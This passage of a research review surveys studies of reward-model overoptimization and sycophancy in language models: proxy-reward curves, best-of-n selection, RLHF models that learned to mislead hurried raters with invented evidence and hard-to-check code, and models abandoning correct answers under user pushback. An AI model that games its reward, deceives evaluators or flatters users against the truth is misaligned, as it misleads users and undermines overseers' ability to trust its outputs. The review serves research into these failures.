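*K* is the KL distance that the developer allows, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. *M* sets a limit because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses and give no information about any others. Even someone who knew which of those responses was best would gain little from a longer list, because the highest of many draws from a bell curve grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. The allowed distance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A smaller distance leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

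To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the predicted square-root-of-logarithm curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, and a plain logarithm accounted for 99.0%. Both curves imply steeply diminishing returns. Repeating the gain from increasing comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would require about 1.2 billion comparisons under the first curve and 150 million under the second.

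The trend persisted when the researchers made the gold model's choices noisy, which changed about a third of the labels. These errors were random, so they would average out over many comparisons. The experiment didn't include a bias shared by all raters, which would not average out.

### The same shape without a learned reward model

Some training methods have no separate reward model to exploit. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The increase in a response's log-probability during training acts as an implicit reward.

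Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the human-written one in the dataset. With all three methods, quality rose and then fell as KL distance grew. When the limit on KL distance was loose, models did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, began to overoptimize almost at once, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, was less prone to it, especially under IPO. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these results well, although a quadratic in *d* fitted them about equally well.

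Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little a set of comparisons determines about a model's behavior. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. DPO's objective is optimal when the model gives A and B half the time each, but also when it always gives C, which nobody rated, because the objective depends only on the balance between A and B. In a toy version of language generation, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data. Such a model can drift into responses its raters would have hated, even if the raters made no mistakes.

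Developers can also reward a response for meeting a written list of criteria, called a rubric. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model was trained this way on medical questions. Its gold score, measured on a separate health benchmark, rose to 31.2% at about step 240 and then declined, while its score on the training rubrics kept rising to 72%.

### How far remedies go

An obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons as the model changes, so that the reward model learns about the responses it now has to judge. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to *k* rounds of this, each covering an equal share of the distance:

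gold reward = *d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*)

This amounts to joining *k* copies of the single-round curve end to end, so four rounds would reach a peak four times as high. They expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a simulated rater of 7 billion parameters. In the first round, gold reward dropped below its starting level at large KL distances. By the fourth, it stayed positive at similar distances with every method they tried for reusing the comparisons. The best results came from training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarting the language model from its supervised fine-tuned version. Gains shrank after about three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained with every method.

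The formula assumes that each round continues from the previous round's language model, but this approach performed worst. A model that had overoptimized early never recovered, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This result doesn't cleanly refute the formula, because the formula's best case has each round stop at its peak, whereas Wolf and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps.

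*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) proposes another approach, which is to combine several reward models so that a response must score well on all of them or on average. Wolf and colleagues averaged the reward models from successive rounds and found no significant gain over using the latest one alone. With larger reward models, such combinations came close to the best method by the fourth round.

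Fresh feedback helps most when the reward model has learned a specific error. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The paper proposes feeding the language model's internal activations to the reward model during training, because these activations differed markedly between normal and overoptimized responses.

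*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between how accurately a reward model predicts preferences and the quality of the language model trained on it, so developers also can't choose a reward model by accuracy alone.

The remaining option is to stop optimizing when the gold score peaks. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm finds the best number of drafts or strength of preference for high scores. It needs a sample of responses with both proxy and gold scores, so it can only be as good as the available gold standard.

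### What the simulated gold standard leaves out

In all the simulations with a gold reward model, the gold model represents human approval. When its score falls while the proxy's rises, the proxy has diverged from the simulated rater, which is the reward–approval gap. These curves cannot show the approval–correctness gap, because the experiments don't measure correctness separately from the simulated rater's score. GPT-4's preferences between summaries have the same limitation, since they also stand in for a human judge's.

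Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They write that overoptimization can also come from a mismatch between the labels and what people want, as when raters choose options that only appear to match their intent. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

Suppose a gold model scores agreeing with a user's false belief higher than correcting it, as Shapira and colleagues found several public reward models did on a substantial minority of prompts. Any remedy that brings the proxy closer to the gold model would then make the language model more sycophantic, and its gold score would rise. So the rise and fall of the gold curve don't show whether approval leads toward the truth or away from it.

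The simulations may understate the gap between reward and approval. Gao and colleagues note that reward models correlate substantially with one another. Their proxies and gold model all had the same architecture, and if they shared blind spots that people lack, a proxy would diverge more from real raters than it did from the gold model.

### Curves scored against an answer key

For mathematics and programming problems, the gold standard can instead be a program that checks the answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used recent reward models that rank near the top of a standard benchmark to score 10,000 responses to each of many such problems.

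Best-of-*n* succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, a few wrong answers will eventually reach the very top. For scores that follow bell curves, this happens at roughly:

*n* = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

Suppose the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. The crossover comes at about 3,000 drafts if right answers score 2 points higher on average, and at about 7 drafts if they score only 1 point higher. Selection can do harm even with bell curves because the errors here are related to correctness, being larger for wrong answers.

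Real reward models often fit this description. Yano and colleagues found that right answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases, and that in 71% of cases wrong answers also had more variable scores. Even so, more drafts usually helped. With one reward model of 8 billion parameters, accuracy across all problems rose from 33.5% with 32 drafts to 39.5% with 8,192. On the problems where overoptimization occurred, accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. That group includes only problems where selection went wrong, so this drop shows how bad the failure can be, not how common it is.

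The quality of the reward model makes a large difference. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) applied best-of-8,192 to a small language model on school mathematics problems. Compared with taking a single answer, the weakest of their four reward models lowered accuracy by 5.6%, and the largest raised it by 13.1%. They also proposed a selection rule that gives less weight to extreme scores. With the weakest reward model, this rule brought accuracy back to about the single-answer level but did not clearly improve on it.

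Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that doesn't need an answer key. It splits the scores into two clusters and stops drafting when the lower-scoring cluster looks likely to overtake the higher one. On the problems with overoptimization, this raised final accuracy from 4.9% to 8.6%, and it used 28% fewer drafts overall. But the rule assumes that the cluster with the higher average score contains the right answers, and for a moral question that assumption is itself in dispute.

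Reinforcement learning can do more damage. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model trained against a proxy reward lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 held-out questions. It went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The paper describes the behaviour as strategic abstention, so some of the loss may come from questions the model avoided answering. On a smaller test set, accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 while the KL distance was still below 0.01, so a limit on KL distance would have given little protection. Gao and colleagues had warned that a very small but well-targeted change could greatly alter a model's behaviour.

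The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes from such cases that optimization systematically pushes models toward flaws that the evaluator can't detect. That seems too strong, given that accuracy was still rising at 8,192 drafts for most of the reward models above. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample to any such general rule. If a proxy overrates every response by the same amount, all its scores are wrong, but it still ranks the responses perfectly, so selecting on it does no harm.

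Answer keys make it possible to test a reward model for correctness, but they measure the reward–approval and approval–correctness gaps together, so a preference for a wrong proof could come from either one. A preference for right answers is equally ambiguous, because reward models are usually built from pretrained language models, and the preference may come partly from mathematics learned in pretraining and not only from the human raters' judgments.

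## Experiments that check raters' approval against known answers

Directly measuring the gap between approval and correctness requires human raters and an answer key for the same responses. Sharma and colleagues used both in 2023, at the end of a study that began by examining how commercial models behave.

### Five assistants on four tasks

The models were Claude 1.3 and Claude 2 from Anthropic, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and Llama 2 from Meta. All five are several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Researchers still use versions of the tasks.

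In the first task, a user asked for comments on a maths solution, a poem or a short argument, and sometimes added that they liked it, disliked it or had written it. The assistants were more positive about the same text when the user said they liked it and more negative when the user said they disliked it. One argument correctly explained that the sun looks white from space because sunlight mixes all the visible colours. Claude 2 called this argument strong when the user liked it, but when the user disliked it, Claude 2 wrote that it rested on a flawed premise and wrongly denied that sunlight is such a mixture.

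In the second task, the assistant answered a question and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 changed its answer 32% of the time and Claude 1.3 86% of the time. Claude 1.3 also admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions, whether or not it had made one. Changes from right to wrong outnumbered changes from wrong to right, and Claude 1.3's average accuracy fell by 27%. The exception was a set of algebra problems, where reasoning through the question again sometimes helped. Results were similar when the assistant had stated at least 95% confidence in its answer.

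In the third task, the user added a tentative opinion to the question. A wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by up to 27% (for Llama 2), even though the user said they were really not sure about it. GPT-4 was the least affected. In the fourth task, the user asked for an analysis of a famous poem and credited it to the wrong poet. An assistant would discuss John Donne's "Song" as Sylvia Plath's if the user credited it to her, although it could name Donne when asked who wrote it.

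### What the preference data rewarded

An assistant could pick up these habits without any rater wanting them, so Sharma and colleagues turned to the ratings. They took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 label each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted this model:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

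Each φ is 1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they have equal amounts, and each α is the weight of that feature. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the difference in reward written as a weighted sum of named features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs both made a response more likely to win, other things being equal. Agreement was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Strong optimization can magnify an effect of that size, as in the earlier worked example, where a slightly weaker preference led to a large rise in agreement with a false claim.

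This analysis shows what raters tended to prefer, but it measures truthfulness by GPT-4's judgments rather than against known answers.

Optimization had mixed effects. The reward model behind Claude 2 was trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI-generated judgments of harmlessness. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 drafts, the selected responses were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a wrong attribution. But wrong attributions and biased feedback both became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. With an older reward model, reinforcement learning increased biased feedback and the adoption of users' answers, while wrong attributions showed no clear trend. The covariance formula would predict results like these if agreement gets a higher reward than correction on some kinds of prompt and a lower one on others.

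Sharma and colleagues also gave the Claude 2 reward model a modified conversation, in which the user first asked for truthful answers and the assistant promised to give them. The reward model then consistently selected less sycophantic responses, so it must have held some information about truth that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

### Persuasive falsehoods against corrections

For the part of their study that checks raters' approval against known answers, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from an existing test of truthfulness and a podcast on health myths, and the rest came from GPT-4. One of the researchers checked GPT-4's suggestions using web searches. In each test case, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment.

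The researchers sorted the claims into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The easiest group includes the claim that sound can travel through a vacuum, and the hardest includes the claim that all cells have a nucleus. Claude 2 gave 76% of the claims less than a 1% chance of being true, so only about the two hardest groups were at all difficult for it.

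The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive falsehood higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare corrections were single sentences such as "I don't think that's right", so this result partly reflects a preference for full paragraphs over one-line replies. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher than the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time.

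The falsehoods had a large advantage. The researchers instructed a model to deceive people subtly, then kept the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by another reward model. If those scores followed a bell curve, the best attempt would be about 3.6 standard deviations above the average. The explained corrections didn't go through this selection. The comparison therefore tests them against falsehoods heavily optimized for approval, and is only weak evidence of how often ordinary falsehoods win.

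Crowd-workers then chose between the falsehoods and the explained corrections. Five people judged each misconception, for 1,330 choices in all. They usually preferred the truth, but less reliably as the difficulty rose. They were asked only which response was better and were told not to check facts elsewhere, which probably made them easier to fool. But none of them was the user who held the misconception, and someone judging a correction of their own belief might well have judged it less favorably.

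Errors in the answer key could explain part of the rise with difficulty. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a few of the misconceptions may be true. Because difficulty depended on how plausible Claude 2 rated a claim, any true claim would probably have landed among the hardest, and a rater who agreed with it would be counted as fooled. The hardest group includes the claim that people eat worse than they used to because of processed food, which is more disputable than plainly false. Such errors probably don't explain the whole trend, since most of the hardest claims are clearly false.

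In a last test, the researchers drew 4,096 responses from the model with the deceptive instructions and used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best. Selection made truthful responses more common overall, but for the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen responses were still sycophantic. A selector that always took a truthful response when there was one would have left about 25%. So in roughly half of the hardest cases, the reward model picked a sycophantic response when a truthful one was available.

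### Raters against the clock

A rater can prefer one response to another without judging it to be true. Wen and colleagues asked their raters whether an answer was correct, and paid them more for accurate judgments. They compared answers from before and after RLHF to see how training on approval affected the raters' judgment.

In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage but had only three minutes, and reading it at a normal pace would take around fifteen. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed every test in the benchmark, 34 on average.

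Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and once with a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' replies. For programming, the reward was the rule based on the two easiest tests. In all three setups, approval rose but correctness barely changed.

| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
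|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The error rates are more informative than the rise in approval. When half the answers are right, the share of right answers that raters accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept equals 1 − 2 × the error rate. About half were right in the setup with the general reward model, so raters accepted right answers about 18 percentage points more often than wrong ones before training, and only about 4 points more often afterwards. If half were also right in the other question-answering setup, raters would have gone from accepting right answers 14 points more often to accepting wrong answers 17 points more often, making approval inversely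 related to correctness.

The raters didn't try less hard after the model was trained. They still used the full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of the raters, depending on the setup, made more errors after the training, so a few gullible people can't account for the result.

Raters' comments suggest how training changed the models' answers. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the earlier version's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or contradicted its own answer. After training, the model's arguments were more consistent, and one included made-up economic statistics that a rater cited as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so raters relied on a few tests of their own instead of reading it. One of its programs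 passed every test that a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the first test a rater tried.

For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness. Correctness increased, approval rose only slightly or fell, and raters mistook wrong answers for correct ones much less often than after training on the approval proxies. In the question-answering task, the models' explanations were generally unconvincing and left raters unsure, because training had not rewarded good explanations.

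### What the re-examination found

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published a re-examination of this study, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* While repeating the question-answering experiment to build on it, they noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original project's starting model already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

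The cause was in the training code, which cut each story to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The model being trained therefore usually had to guess the answer and make the guess sound convincing. The reward models were given only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story.

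Chandna and colleagues fixed the setup that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards. Reward and accuracy then rose together. Accuracy went from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

They also ran a version with the newer model and prompts but without the story text. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as reward rose, so the original decline seems to have also depended on the older model or its prompts. The researchers didn't have enough compute to find out which.

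The re-examination repaired only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often timed raters would accept the repaired model's wrong answers. That model might be right more often and still be more persuasive when it is wrong.

For programming, Chandna and colleagues found milder problems. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to check. They doubted that this explained most of the effect, but didn't test it.

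The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. A hurried person can't check a long passage, so a reward model that doesn't see the passage imitates that kind of supervision. The researchers had not told the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They also said that training software commonly cuts off long inputs, as do companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories. They still describe the deception as unintended, but accept that intention comes in degrees.

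The reply is more convincing about the reward models than about the model being trained. A reward model that can't check the text is a fair, if extreme, imitation of a hurried rater. But a developer who wanted correct answers would not normally hide the text from the model that has to answer. The paper also called its training "standard, innocuous practices" and didn't mention that the stories were missing.

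The human measurements are still valid. Raters who worked under a time limit and were paid to be right accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained than before. But the experiment no longer shows that ordinary RLHF has this effect on question answering. The programming result is now the stronger evidence, because most problem descriptions were complete and the raters' own tests failed to expose many wrong programs.

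The faulty setup accidentally approximated the relationship between approval and moral truth in premise 3, because without the story the reward could barely track whether an answer was right. Accuracy stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing, while the arguments became more persuasive. Once both models could see the evidence, training on a learned proxy for approval made the answers more accurate.

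Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that vague concepts, fragile datasets and too few causal tests lead researchers studying deception and sycophancy to overinterpret what models do.

### Time, practice and help

Wen and colleagues used a single time limit for each task, so their results can't show how much of the raters' error came from haste. For the questions about passages, however, a group of three to five people with no time limit had decided which choice was correct. The gap between approval and correctness in that task is therefore a gap between hurried and unhurried human judgment, and enough time and pooling of opinions would close it by definition.

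*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment at Google DeepMind. Online workers, who could look things up, judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models. The answer key came from more careful human raters. In the first wave, 475 workers agreed with the key 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict on each sentence raised agreement to 80.6%, which suggests that part of the individual error was noise that averages out. An AI fact-checker with a search engine agreed with the key 87.7% of the time.

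The gap again widened with difficulty. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people's majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time, compared with about 82% on the rest. The AI's accuracy fell much further, to 60.5%, so the best policy was to have people decide the hard cases and leave the rest to the AI.

Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways of showing raters the AI's work. Only one clearly improved their accuracy on the hard sentences, raising individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed raters the search results and quotations the AI had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not measurably fall when it was wrong.

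Showing raters the AI's verdict with its reasoning had a larger effect in both directions. Raters did best when the AI was right, with 84% to 86% accuracy, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Confident explanations swayed people whether or not the conclusions were true. Raters resisted this better when they saw two explanations for opposite verdicts, but that format didn't improve their accuracy either.

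By a third wave of the experiment, unaided workers from the same pool agreed with the key 82.7% of the time. Showing workers evidence alone no longer improved their accuracy, and the full display, with verdict and confidence, reduced it. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement among unaided workers to practice, but spending longer on each rating may also have helped. Workers took about 2.4 minutes per rating in the first wave and an average of 4.6 minutes in the third, though the third-wave figure includes the groups with assistance. The experiment can't separate the effect of experience from that of working more slowly.

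Extra research doesn't always make people more accurate. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a version of GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and asked them to judge its answers to questions outside their expertise. Neither of the two simple forms of assistance they tested helped overall. In one study, reading the model's arguments for both possible answers helped people when its own answer was wrong. In the other, people searched the internet to check long answers and were then more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

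Part of the explanation may be that earlier experiments let people use what they already knew. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a model did better than either alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. Much of the joint success could have come from participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. This strategy works less well the further questions go beyond what people know, and it gives them no way to notice when the model is wrong.

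Recchia and colleagues also cite an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which a model argued for a single answer that was right only half the time. The judges heard no opposing argument and had no independent evidence. As the arguing models became more capable, judges agreed with them more often and were right less often.

### Giving up right answers in 2026

Developers have had three years to work on the sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues described, and it has become much rarer on short tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran that team's probes on small and mid-sized models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The sycophancy rate was 0% in 22 of 24 combinations of model, method and probe. The paper takes this to mean that the test has become too easy for such models, not that the problem has gone. The other two rates were 3.3% and 6.7%, which would fit one and two failures in 30 prompts.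 If every combination used 30 prompts, a model with a true rate of nearly 10% could still have scored zero.

Other short tests still find reversals. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a neutral "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers. When the user asserted something false, models switched from a correct judgment to an incorrect one in 13% to 27.5% of cases. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which performed best when unchallenged, did so in 18%.

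Such rates should be compared carefully because studies count different things. A challenged model may switch to a wrong answer or just withdraw the right one without offering another. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested eight models on 568 questions with four kinds of pushback, and warns that combining the two outcomes can reverse a comparison. In one model, suppressing an internal pattern associated with giving in reduced switches by 4.8 percentage points, about a quarter of the original rate, but hardly affected withdrawals. The wording of the challenge also matters. For one of the smaller models, a difference between kinds of pushback disappeared when the researchers averaged over several phrasings.

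The length of the conversation matters more than either of these. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, a simulated user keeps arguing for a false belief. The rates below are the share of 100 questions on which each model had failed to hold the correct position by a given turn.

| Model | Lacked the right answer at the start | By turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 45% | 65% |
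| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 93% | 97% |

A test that stopped at turn 5 would have missed more than half of GPT-5.6 Terra's failures. After the first turn, a reply counted as a failure only if the model asserted the false belief in its own voice and without conditions. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own, which could have biased its score. A human annotator who checked a sample of the verdicts on these questions agreed with 86% of them.

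The simulated user could never concede and had to bring a new argument every turn, chosen from a list almost entirely of fallacies. Few real users would keep this up for 25 turns, so the final column is a better measure of endurance than of how often people receive wrong answers. Appeals to emotion, which have no bearing on whether a factual claim is true, were the tactic most often followed by a weaker reply.

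A model's reasoning often still contained the correct position when the model failed, as in the stoplight conversation. Where Tang and colleagues could read the reasoning, they found this in 50% to 89% of the failures they analysed.

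## Where sycophancy comes from: preference data, training stages and a deployed model

The second premise of the recast argument is that selection for approval has strongly shaped a trained model's moral verdicts. How well sycophancy supports this premise depends on where the model learned it. One would expect selection for approval to make a model agree with people, but a model could also pick up the habit from the text it learns to predict or the example responses it learns to imitate. In that case, the finished model's sycophancy would be weak evidence of what raters approve of.

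### Whether raters prefer unwarranted agreement

Agreement often deserves approval, because users are often right. Sharma and colleagues found in a regression that raters favoured responses matching a user's beliefs, but the regression didn't distinguish warranted from unwarranted agreement.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used a language model to identify inappropriate agreement. The model labeled each claim in a user's message as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable, and placed the response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Agreement counted as inappropriate only if the claim called for correction or qualification. The model's verdict matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test responses.

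They applied the grader to three public collections of human choices. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowd-workers picked the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, users voted between two replies, usually from different models. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four responses. The main measure, the margin, is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one. The last two rows of the table instead compare how often preferred and rejected responses made each kind of mistake.

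| Margin, in percentage points | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Inappropriate agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Inappropriate pushback | −2.5 | −4.1 | −0.7 |

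Raters leaned only slightly toward agreement. Excluding ties, they chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment. Some of that preference was for agreement with true claims.

Preferred responses were slightly more likely than rejected ones to endorse a claim that needed correcting, but less likely to challenge a valid one. Counting both kinds of mistake together, preferred responses made slightly fewer in all three datasets, although the difference in HH-RLHF is only about 0.2 points. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the labels. When judging whether a response was inappropriately agreeable, two other grading models agreed with the first only 71% and 78% of the time.

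The datasets differ most on moral and interpersonal claims that the grader labelled invalid. In one of the researchers' examples of moral sycophancy, a landlord ignored black mould for six months, a child became ill, and the tenant plans to destroy the landlord's ratings using several accounts. A sycophantic reply supports posting about him across platforms, while a better one expresses sympathy but distinguishes one honest review from a campaign of fake ones. On invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters preferred the more validating response by 23.4 points, compared with −2.3 in Community Alignment. If the Community Alignment figure rests on only a few hundred comparisons, it could easily be chance, so it is safer to assume that these annotators had no clear preference.

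For moral claims, the label "invalid" is only the grading model's judgment. The figures therefore show that the two groups of raters favoured different things, but not which group was closer to moral truth. The difference may also come partly from the datasets' different prompts and responses. In Community Alignment, 70% of comparisons were ties, so its annotators had less to choose between.

Voters' preferences also depended on how the user presented the claim. When a user in Chatbot Arena made an invalid claim but seemed open to criticism, the margin was −3.5, so voters slightly preferred the less agreeable response. When the claim was valid and the user seemed closed to criticism, the margin was +21.8.

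### Sycophancy without human raters

A developer can also produce sycophancy without asking people to rate responses. From a catalogue of values that AI models had expressed in real conversations, Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus then wrote a scoring guide for each value. The instructions it was given didn't mention sycophancy, but its guide for social harmony favoured responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

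The researchers trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning against each guide, and separately against a guide that favoured the opposite of the value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% under the opposite guides and 37.9% under a neutral one. The gap between emphasising a value and favouring its opposite went in the same direction for all 20 values, and its average grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3.0 at step 1,000. The researchers had looked for values that would have this effect, and when they drew 20 at random, the gaps went both ways. Still, the experiment shows that training on a reasonable-sounding description of good conduct can teach a model to flatter without any rater asking for flattery.

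Sycophancy can rise without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages in which fictional users pressed doubtful claims. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points. The rate rose in every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. Long conversations with personal content raised the rate by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when they came from another fictional user, whereas an equally long exchange about science and maths lowered it by 1.5 points.

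The researchers expect smaller effects with real users, who reveal their views less neatly than invented ones. We also can't tell from this result where the models learned to use a profile this way. They may have learned it from raters who rewarded responses that suited the user, or from ordinary text, in which people often adjust what they say to their audience.

Without any profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% across the 14 models. Some of this range may come from the test, since a Claude model wrote the messages and a Gemini model graded the replies. But a difference that large suggests developers have a good deal of control over how sycophantic their models become.

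### Sycophancy after each training stage

Researchers can only find out when a model becomes sycophantic if they have copies of it from several points in training, which most developers don't release. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three open model families that include these copies. They tested each copy in three ways. In the first test, a user disputes a correct answer, sometimes with invented evidence. In the second, a user describes their background and opinions and asks which side of a debate the model supports. The third covers what the researchers call social sycophancy. People mostly ask for personal advice, and a grading model checks whether the response validates their feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable assumption.

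| Sycophancy rate (%) | Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a right answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
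| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the fine-tuned model already had at least 92% of the preference-trained model's score. Preference training raised the score in four comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. Across all nine, the score rose by about 0.3 points on average.

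Three of the four increases were in OLMo 3, and the fourth was in how often Tülu 3 sided with the user's opinion. SmolLM3 used a version of Tülu 3's preference data, but its opinion score didn't change. It already sided with users 92% of the time, which left little room for an increase.

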